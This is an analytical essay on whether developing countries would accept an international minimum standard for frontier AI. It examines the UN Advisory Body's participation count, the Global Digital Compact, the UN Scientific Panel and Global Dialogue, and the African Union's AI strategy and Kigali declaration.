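# Developing countries and minimum standards for frontier AI: their priorities, their objections and the question of legitimacy

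## What a minimum standard for frontier AI is, and what the objection to it says

A minimum standard for frontier AI would be a set of duties for every company building the most capable AI models, wherever it is based. No such standard is in force worldwide. Several governments want one, and it would probably grow out of European, British and American texts and those of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Many developing countries object that such a standard would reflect its drafters' priorities. They ask for access to the technology, help in building their own capacity and a share of AI's benefits. "Developing countries", or the Global South, here means the states that negotiate as such at the United Nations, largely through a coalition called the Group of 77, although they do not form a single bloc on AI.

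A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a rash, whereas older systems did one job each. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China.

Frontier AI is hard to define in law because the frontier moves. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive, cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This relative definition keeps up with the technology but invites argument about who falls under it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning,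 and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A fixed compute threshold is easier to check but becomes outdated as the technology advances.

The case for an international minimum standard starts with the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, gives the example of biological design tools, software that could help someone build a biological weapon. If one country fails to stop such a tool from being published, the whole world may be exposed. Strict rules in one country also give companies a reason to train or release their models in countries with looser rules, and give governments a reason to keep their own rules light. A common minimum standard would reduce these incentives.

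It is less obvious which states have to agree to a minimum standard. Adan, writing shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, explains why rich countries like to start among themselves: small groups agree faster, only a few states host the leading developers, and other countries often later adopt what a small group has settled. But capabilities spread as AI gets cheaper to build, so the regime will eventually need the states it left out, and by then they may distrust it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a paper on the bodies governments set up to test AI, considers three possible memberships for the standards work: the states that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, a group built around the United States and China, or everyone.

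### The texts it would draw on

Five texts are the likeliest raw material, and none of them is a treaty.

The oldest is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of 11 voluntary actions that the G7 leaders agreed in October 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now runs a voluntary scheme for reporting on the code, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

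The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that 16 companies made in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers that have published a safety policy.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a recall and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026).

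California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March, and the act will apply from 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

These texts overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including the EU code, the Seoul commitments and both state laws. It reports that under all nine, a developer is expected to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess what dangerous things a model can do and reduce the risks it finds. Nearly all also cover security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The G7 code, which CSIS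 did not compare, contains softer versions of the same duties.

Rules on incident reporting are less consistent. The Seoul commitments do not require developers to report incidents, and the G7 code sets no deadline for doing so. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer has 72 hours. According to CSIS, the usual limit is 15 days in California and, depending on the harm, two to 15 days under the EU code. The California and New York laws both shorten the limit to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

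Companies have begun to treat the overlap as one set of obligations. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. So something like a minimum standard already exists for firms that sell in both markets, though it is low, at least on the American side. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an American advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. New York can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework. In the EU, the Commission can go further and order a developer to reduce a risk.

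### Two kinds of legitimacy

Whether other countries would accept such a floor is a question of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) distinguishes two grounds on which people accept being governed. A rule has input legitimacy when the people it governs have a fair say and it reflects the preferences they have expressed, and output legitimacy when it solves a problem they share.

Suppose the residents of a block of flats keep bicycles in the stairwell. If they vote to ban them, a cyclist who voted against the ban may still comply because the vote was fair. If a fire inspector imposes the ban without consulting anyone, the cyclist may comply because a clear stairwell saves lives. But if the inspector has never visited the building and is working from the plans of another one, the cyclist has had no say and also has some reason to doubt that the ban will make the building safer.

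Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, argues that the purpose of legitimacy is to secure voluntary compliance with rules that people would rather not follow. In his account, national governments and courts put EU law into effect, so the EU does not have to face its citizens directly. Citizens and firms comply because they accept their own state as legitimate, while the EU needs legitimacy in the eyes of its member states, which could otherwise stall in carrying out its law. An international AI standard would be in a weaker position still, with no court or police of its own.

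### Four claims inside the objection

Critics usually make the objection as a single complaint that rich countries are imposing their rules. It contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The authorship claim is that a few states wrote the rules. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency in 2024, drew on a review of more than 470 sets of AI principles from 2011 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds came from Europe, the United States and China, 5% from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2% from Africa. The review covered ethical principles of every kind, so it is limited evidence about frontier rules in particular. CSIS addresses those rules more directly, attributing the similarity between the EU code and the American laws to a shared circle of experts, companies and campaign groups. For example, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford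 researcher, helped lead one of the EU code's working groups and co-wrote the report that California commissioned on frontier policy. CSIS adds that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent". A count by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI of which states take part in the main governance initiatives also supports the claim.

A drafting record showing that a developing country asked for a change and got it would be better evidence against the authorship claim than attendance lists, which alone would not refute it. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions invite more people in without shifting the power to set the agenda and make decisions.

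The content claim is that the rules address the dangers that worry their drafters. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) contrasts misuse with "missed use". In its account, countries with advanced AI industries fear weapons, disinformation and loss of control, while developing countries fear missing out on gains in farming, health and schooling. Testing the claim means comparing the dangers that a text requires developers to look for with the harms that people in poorer countries actually face. New York's law gives the claim some support. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of a few listed types, such as help with a biological weapon. A series of bad medical translations that each harmed one patient would therefore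 not count.

Two points count against this objection. First, pathogens and cyberattacks spread beyond the countries that worry about them, and a state with a weak health system or old software may suffer more from either. Second, some of the texts cover more than these dangers. The EU's rules also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the G7 code asks developers to give priority to AI for health, education and the climate. Missed use is in any case a complaint about what the standard leaves undone, and an odd one to make against a safety test, which can find a danger in a model but cannot put the model in a clinic.

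The cost claim is that the burden falls on countries that had no part in making the rules. T20 Brasil describes a case from Kenya, where lawmakers tabled a bill that would have made companies buy a costly licence before releasing an AI model. The idea was then popular among American lawmakers and large American AI firms, but Kenyan start-ups protested. The example shows how costs could arise, but the burden came from a domestic bill, and a minimum standard limited to frontier developers would not have applied to those start-ups. Compute thresholds like New York's exempt nearly every company in the developing world outside China. The claim therefore depends on evidence that costs reach these countries indirectly, for example because governments copy EU law for their own small firms (part of what scholars call the Brussels effect) or because developers pass their expenses on to customers.

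The claim that rules will restrict access to the technology matters most for countries that build no frontier models themselves. LaForge argues that a regime concerned with containment would entrench the big incumbents and hold back newcomers elsewhere. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive shows that a government can cut off foreign users overnight on security grounds, but not that a minimum standard would do so, because Washington acted alone and under no such standard. The claim would have stronger support if a testing duty led a developer to withhold a model from poorer countries while selling it in rich ones. Evidence that developers released models on equal terms after the rules took effect would count against it.

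Only the authorship claim is about input legitimacy. The other three are about what the rules do, so a fairer drafting process would not by itself resolve them. Good results would also not satisfy a government that objects because it was not consulted.

### Rule-writing states and frontier-holding states

The governments described as "the states that wrote the rules" mostly do not control the technology. The EU, for example, wrote the most demanding of the five texts but hosts few frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the best known of these, the French company Mistral, last on safety, and also failed one American company, xAI, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. The EU's power comes from its market, because developers that want European customers have to obey European law.

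China hosts several frontier developers but wrote none of the five texts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, later signed similar pledges at home. The European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code includes no Chinese developer. China does regulate its own companies, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds the two countries closest on one practical matter, testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. An agreement on such testing would give a minimum standard some content that the G7 and the EU did not dictate. Png observes that China also complicates any division between North and South, because it sells technology and exports standards to developing countries while claiming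 to be one of them.

Most frontier AI is developed in the United States, but the binding rules among the five come from two of its states, California and New York, and the federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Foreign governments, however, have no representation in either state's government and not much of a diplomatic channel to it.

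Because of this split, a developing country has to take different demands to different powers. The EU can offer a say in how a code develops, but it has few frontier models to share. The United States and China, with the companies they host, can give or refuse access whether or not they ever sign a common standard.

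## The UN Advisory Body's report and what came of it

The best-known evidence for the authorship claim comes from the UN. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives.

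The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They served in a personal capacity and did not represent governments or employers, though they included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and James Manyika, a Google executive and one of the two co-chairs. The report records a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

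The group consulted widely but unevenly. It received more than 250 written submissions, held 18 expert sessions on subjects such as farming, health and children, and polled 348 experts from 68 countries about AI's risks. The report's annex lists 47 consultations in 2024 and labels 15 of them European, seven North American, three Latin American and two African. Some of those labels seem to follow the venue (a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union counts as European), so the list is less reliable on whom the group heard than on where it went. In the poll, half of the respondents were nationals of Western countries and 19% were Africans.

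The Advisory Body found three gaps in how the world governs AI. The representation gap is that whole regions have no part in the main initiatives. The coordination gap is that these initiatives and the UN's own agencies work separately, which could leave the world with incompatible sets of rules. The implementation gap is that commitments seldom lead to results, partly because companies comply only if they choose to, and partly because many countries lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI at all. None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, but this is only a rough proxy for access to AI computing power because most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

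The Advisory Body argues for wider representation on grounds of both kinds of legitimacy. It holds that people affected by AI should have a say in governing it, and that rules will work less well if they leave out most states. The second argument is weaker for a frontier minimum standard than for AI rules in general, because so few states host frontier developers. In the short run, China's absence would harm such a standard more than the absence of a hundred states that host none. The Advisory Body conceded that small groups make sense at an early stage, while governments are still experimenting.

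### The count of seven initiatives

The sample consists of:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement from the second (2024)

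The Advisory Body counted how many of the seven each of the 193 states was party to. Being party to one generally meant that the state's government had endorsed the text.

| Initiatives joined | States | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 23 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 21 | 10.9% |
| 0 | 118 | 61.1% |

Only 75 states, or 39%, had joined any of the seven initiatives, and 44 of those had joined just one or two. There were 211 memberships out of a possible 1,351, an average of about 30 states per initiative.

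The regional split is starker. Africa had 48 of its 54 states missing from all seven, Asia and the Pacific had 44 of 54, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 25 of 33. Only one of the 23 states in the UN's Eastern European group was missing from all seven, and no Western state was.

The seven states at the top are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7. This result was almost inevitable, because one of the seven sampled texts is a statement by G7 ministers, so no other state could have scored seven. The two states that scored six must have joined everything open to them, so without the G7 text, nine states would be party to all six remaining initiatives. The G20 principles also come from a group with a fixed membership, so a state outside both groups could hardly have scored above five.

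Removing the G7 text would not change the count of 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives, because every G7 state had also joined the other six. The 118 is therefore more reliable than the count of seven countries that had joined every initiative, and the seven should carry little weight in an argument about exclusion.

The Advisory Body also chose not to count a state as a party merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. This understates the influence of smaller EU members, which have some voice in the G7 through the EU. Crediting every African state with any text that the African Union had joined would at most remove the 48 African states from the group that is party to none, leaving 70 states, still more than a third of the UN. Even that would overstate African participation, because the African Union joined the G20 only in 2023, four years after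 the G20 adopted its AI principles.

The sample also leaves out texts adopted at the UN and purely regional ones. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The Advisory Body excluded these openly because it wanted to measure initiatives outside the UN. But people who cite the figure as proof that 118 countries have no part in governing AI are overstating what it shows. The figure also counts states rather than people, and the 118 don't include China, India, Indonesia or Brazil, because all four belong to the G20. The sample ends in May 2024, before the summits in France and India.

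Of the 118 states missing from the initiatives, nine rank among the top 60 countries in an index of AI capacity, according to the slide version of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*. A defender of the small-group approach could say that the initiatives gathered the countries with an AI industry to govern. The Advisory Body answers that countries that only use AI will also feel its effects.

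### What it means to be party to a text

Membership is a poor measure of influence. The table gives a government one point for joining a drafting group, where it can try to change the wording, and the same for endorsing a finished declaration, which it may have had no part in writing. The table also doesn't distinguish uninvited states from those that declined.

The summit texts show that a country's signature is only a loose measure of its influence. The Advisory Body notes that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. China's score was one lower as a result, but it is hard to believe that China had less influence in AI than New Zealand in May 2024.

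The count has a further limit when applied to a frontier standard. Only the G7, Bletchley and Seoul texts deal mainly with the most advanced models, and none of the seven sampled texts is among the five most likely to supply the standard's wording. Two of those five, the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul company pledges, are closely related to sampled texts. The other three, the EU code and the two American state laws, have no counterpart in the sample. Foreign governments had no say in the state laws, so a count that included them would look worse. The figure therefore supports the authorship claim only indirectly. It shows that most developing countries were absent from the groups in which the ideas took shape, but not who wrote which clause.

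### Seven recommendations and no agency

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. Governments turned two of them into institutions and responded to the other five with requests or general encouragement, mostly in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

| Recommendation | What it would do | How governments first responded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new dangers | Agreed to it in the Compact and created it in August 2025 |
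| Policy dialogue | Bring all states together twice a year to compare rules and share news of serious incidents | Agreed to it in the Compact and created it in August 2025, as a yearly meeting |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards and find the gaps | Called on standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing and data | Promised in general terms to help build capacity |
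| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot afford computing, data and testing tools | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
| Data framework | Set common principles for training data and draw up model contracts for sharing it | Encouraged cooperation on high-quality data sets |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and coordinate the UN's work | Asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital matters generally |

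None of the seven recommendations would have set binding rules for frontier developers. The nearest thing to a minimum standard is in a box on the proposed AI office, where the Advisory Body suggested that the policy dialogue should begin with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". The EU code and the Seoul pledges require the same instruments of developers. The Advisory Body also thought that an international agency could one day check companies against safety standards, once these were formalised.

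The report treats frontier risks cautiously. It says that a complete list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand" and proposes starting with who could be hurt, and where. The expert poll may partly explain why frontier dangers do not dominate the report. Of those polled, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, 75% about states using AI in armed conflict, 74% about inequality and 72% about malicious use by criminals and terrorists. Fewer than half were concerned about unintended actions by AI systems, including loss of control.

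However, the poll asked only about the following 18 months, so experts who expected loss of control to become a danger in five years could have answered that they were not concerned. It also dates from May 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Malicious use, which frontier safety rules commonly cover, ranked fourth out of 14 in a sample that was half non-Western, so the poll does not show that frontier risks are a purely Western worry.

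The Secretary-General had asked the group to consider a new international agency, but it decided not to recommend one. It reported that the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce had not been made, and member states showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some of the people it consulted, however, wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth".

The Advisory Body did describe three developments that could justify creating an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their promises. The group pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a partial model, since it helps states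 use nuclear power peacefully in return for guarantees that they will not build nuclear weapons. It doubted that the comparison was close, because nuclear material is scarce and governments control much of it, while AI spreads easily and private companies lead its development.

The Advisory Body appointed nobody to judge whether one of these triggers had been met, leaving the decision to member states. "Prospect" is also a low bar. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the new Scientific Panel, said in July 2026 that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. A government that wanted an agency could use that statement to argue that the first condition had been met. The Advisory Body also warned that a response which waits for a threat to emerge may come too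 late, which is in tension with its own decision to wait.

### The Global Digital Compact

Heads of state adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact* by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact is a political agreement on digital technology, annexed to a wider text, the Pact for the Future. Diplomats had been negotiating it for months, so the report could have influenced it only through earlier drafts, the interim report of December 2023 and the consultations. The Advisory Body certainly had some influence, because the Compact mentions its proposal for a fund by name.

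Consensus was difficult to reach. More than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft passes unless someone objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted UN member states* (2024). At the summit Russia, backed by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, tried unsuccessfully to add a paragraph against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs.

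In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to start a dialogue open to all governments. They also promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, as worded in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. That phrase covers most of what developing countries ask for. But the Compact committed no specific sum to this help, and it asked only for voluntary options for the fund.

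### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

Working out the details took most of another year. Member states first met on the subject in January 2025 and had gone through the draft five times by mid-May, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

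The resolution gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

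These rules give developing countries a firmer place than they have had in any of the frontier texts, but the Panel's powers are modest. It assesses existing research and publishes short thematic briefs and one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments what to require of developers. The mandate omits the quarterly digests and the ad hoc reports on emerging risks that the Advisory Body had wanted. The omission of the ad hoc reports is more serious because models change every few months.

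Letting governments appoint a panel's members also carries a risk. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels depend on a fragile balance. Governments will ignore science that takes no account of political realities, and scientists cannot produce credible findings under political pressure.

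The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe AI systems, human rights, open models, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and the gaps in skills and computing that hold developing countries back. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of each meeting in their own name. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The resolution does not mention sharing information about serious AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had proposed and which would have been the most useful function for frontier safety.

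Money is another constraint. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". It left the travel costs of delegates from developing countries to voluntary donations, so a small state's attendance may depend on a donor.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Negotiators made this limit explicit in the draft in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It excludes military AI, which came second in the Advisory Body's poll and which the group had listed as missing from the major initiatives. Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate for frontier models, because the same model can write hospital software and help plan an attack.

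The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. By either account, more than twice as many states attended as the 75 that appear anywhere in the Advisory Body's count. Attending a meeting is easier than endorsing a text, so the comparison favours the Dialogue, but it does show that many of the governments missing from that count attend when invited.

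Their statements there were less encouraging for a minimum standard. An analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk! compared the statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI governance in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights at all. Many participants called for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security. Universal access to AI technology was the recurring theme, and the one the analysis considered capable of producing actual commitments.

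The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, which acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the same centre, had argued that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement harder. In Scharpf's terms, the Dialogue has strong input legitimacy but has not yet earned output legitimacy.

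### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation places in September 2027. The General Assembly may also decide there whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The Panel first met in March 2026, so the review will fall about halfway through its members' three-year term.

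One could object that the Compact's scope may sideline the countries it was meant to bring in. It lets every state take part in the Dialogue, but the Dialogue excludes military AI and cannot adopt rules. Meanwhile the G7, the European Commission and the American states can keep writing the rules for frontier developers. Governments that want a minimum standard could cite the Dialogue as proof that they had consulted the world, even if nothing said there influenced the text, which would be a global case of Png's paradox of participation.

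The criticism is persuasive, although states might not have approved a more powerful forum without a vote, or at all. The Dialogue's agenda also includes the access and capacity questions that the frontier texts mostly leave aside. How far the Dialogue sidelines developing countries will depend a good deal on the "common understandings". If governments name the testing of frontier models as a priority area, developing countries will have a basis for asking to help write the tests. If governments cover only access and capacity, the states already drafting a minimum standard will continue to decide its content.

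## What the African Union and African governments ask for

Most African governments were not part of the initiatives that the Advisory Body counted, but they have stated what they want from AI in a continental strategy in 2024, a declaration in 2025 and speeches at the UN in September 2026. They ask mostly for computing power, data, skills and money, and for a part in making the rules.

### The Continental AI Strategy

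The fullest of these texts is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the African Union (AU). The AU's Executive Council adopted it at a session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024, two months before the Advisory Body reported. It is a plan without the force of law, which governments are supposed to turn into national strategies. At the time, only six governments (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had a stand-alone AI strategy.

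The summary sets out five focus areas: benefiting from AI, dealing with its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. Farming, health and education are the top three sectors.

The AU's infrastructure requests start with needs more basic than computing clusters, such as reliable electricity. Power cuts are so common that generators often serve as the main source of power. Africa has about 15% of the world's people, but in 2023 it had 1.8% of the world's large data centres, which met roughly a tenth of the continent's demand. The AU also complains that a handful of companies hold most data about Africans, while public bodies lack the means to collect and share their own. It wants regional data pools and rules for moving data across borders. Its plans for skills include coding in primary schools and courses for judges, members of parliament,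 diplomats and school dropouts, as well as policies to keep experts from emigrating.

The AU concedes that evidence on AI's effects in Africa is lacking, and its own figures are inconsistent. It quotes an estimate that AI could add $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP", but elsewhere puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the gain 44%. The International Monetary Fund expects much less, a boost of about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News.

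The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. In 2025 and 2026 the AU and its members were to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in 2028, with 2030 as the end date. The strategy has no overall budget.

### How much of the strategy concerns advanced models

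The policy chapters take up about 27 of the strategy's 63 numbered pages, though page counts are only a crude measure of attention.

| Subject | Pages, roughly |
|---|---|
| Using AI in government, priority sectors and business | 9 |
| Infrastructure, data, skills, research and media literacy | 7 |
| Regional and international cooperation | 4 |
| Governance and regulation | 3 |
| Gender equality, inclusion and diversity | 2 |
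| Safety and security | 2 |
| Investment | 1 |

Safety and security therefore fill about 3% of the document. Much of that concerns disinformation, hate speech, online violence against women and illegal surveillance, which do not require a frontier model. Passages about the dangers of the most advanced systems fill perhaps one page, or under 2%. The figure is low, but this is a development plan for a continent that hosts no frontier developers, and a European industrial strategy might not devote much more space to catastrophic risk.

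The dangers that the African Union does list overlap with those in the frontier texts. They include cyberattacks and the risk to physical safety as generative AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. A footnote attributes the list to an annex to the British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. The AU therefore took part of its account of the risks from one of the governments behind the likely minimum standard. This weakens the idea that the two sides fear entirely different things, although it also suggests that the AU had little research of its own to draw on. The AU calls for African-led studies of short-, medium- and long-term risks.

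Three of the AU's proposals go further: a centre of excellence to analyse AI risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure; an annual conference on AI safety and security; and an independent regional ethics board. The board would review applications from research groups that seek to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Taken literally, this would cover a model trained in San Francisco as well as one trained in Nairobi. It would be stricter in one respect than the laws of California and New York, which do not require developers to ask permission before building a model. But the proposal for the board is only one bullet point long, and the AU has no obvious way to make an American company apply.

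### Africa's part in global rule-making

The African Union's strategy is milder than later African speeches on who writes the rules for AI. The African Union observes that developed countries host most AI forums and that Africa has little presence in them. It gives several reasons: travel is expensive, governments do not always hear about the meetings, officials lack the technical knowledge to follow some of the discussions, and the African experts who take part have often emigrated.

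Some of the states missing from the Advisory Body's count may therefore have been welcome but had no one to send who could follow the discussion. Such a government would gain little from an invitation to help draft a frontier standard unless it also had money for travel and staff to read the drafts.

Africans can carry out most of the remedies themselves. The AU plans to train diplomats, agree on common positions before major meetings, bid to host them and use its seat in the G20. It assigns the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on AI governance, including "future planetary and existential risks". It also tells its members to consider emerging good practice elsewhere and names the EU's AI Act as an example. A government that chooses to borrow from the EU has less reason to complain of imposition, although it may still copy rules that suit a European economy better than its own.

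### The Kigali declaration

Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's copy, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are the only African UN members not on the list.

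The signatories promised computing infrastructure under African control in every region of the continent, with affordable access for universities and start-ups. They also promised open data sets, stronger PhD programmes and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources, and endorsed an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work.

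The 52 governments made no commitment to test advanced models. They endorsed an African scientific panel that would promote research on AI's risks as well as its opportunities, and the preamble refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Most of the governments had not signed the Bletchley or Seoul texts, so the reference suggests that they did not regard the summits as illegitimate. This is weak evidence, because a reference in a preamble creates no obligations.

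Twenty months later, nobody seems to have announced a payment into the Kigali fund. Other proposals have appeared alongside it, and there would be less need for them if the fund were filling up. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, from launch to delivery (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). The next month, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

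Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Its members are seven ministers (from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe) and eight independent figures, including the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, according to The Herald's *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council*. The foundation also paid start-up costs for work on the Council's strategic plan, according to ITWeb's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. Qhala, the company doing that work, was also preparing a governance toolkit, an index of AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre. The foundation's role fits poorly with the AU's strategy, which holds that AI development in Africa should depend mainly on African money to be sovereign.

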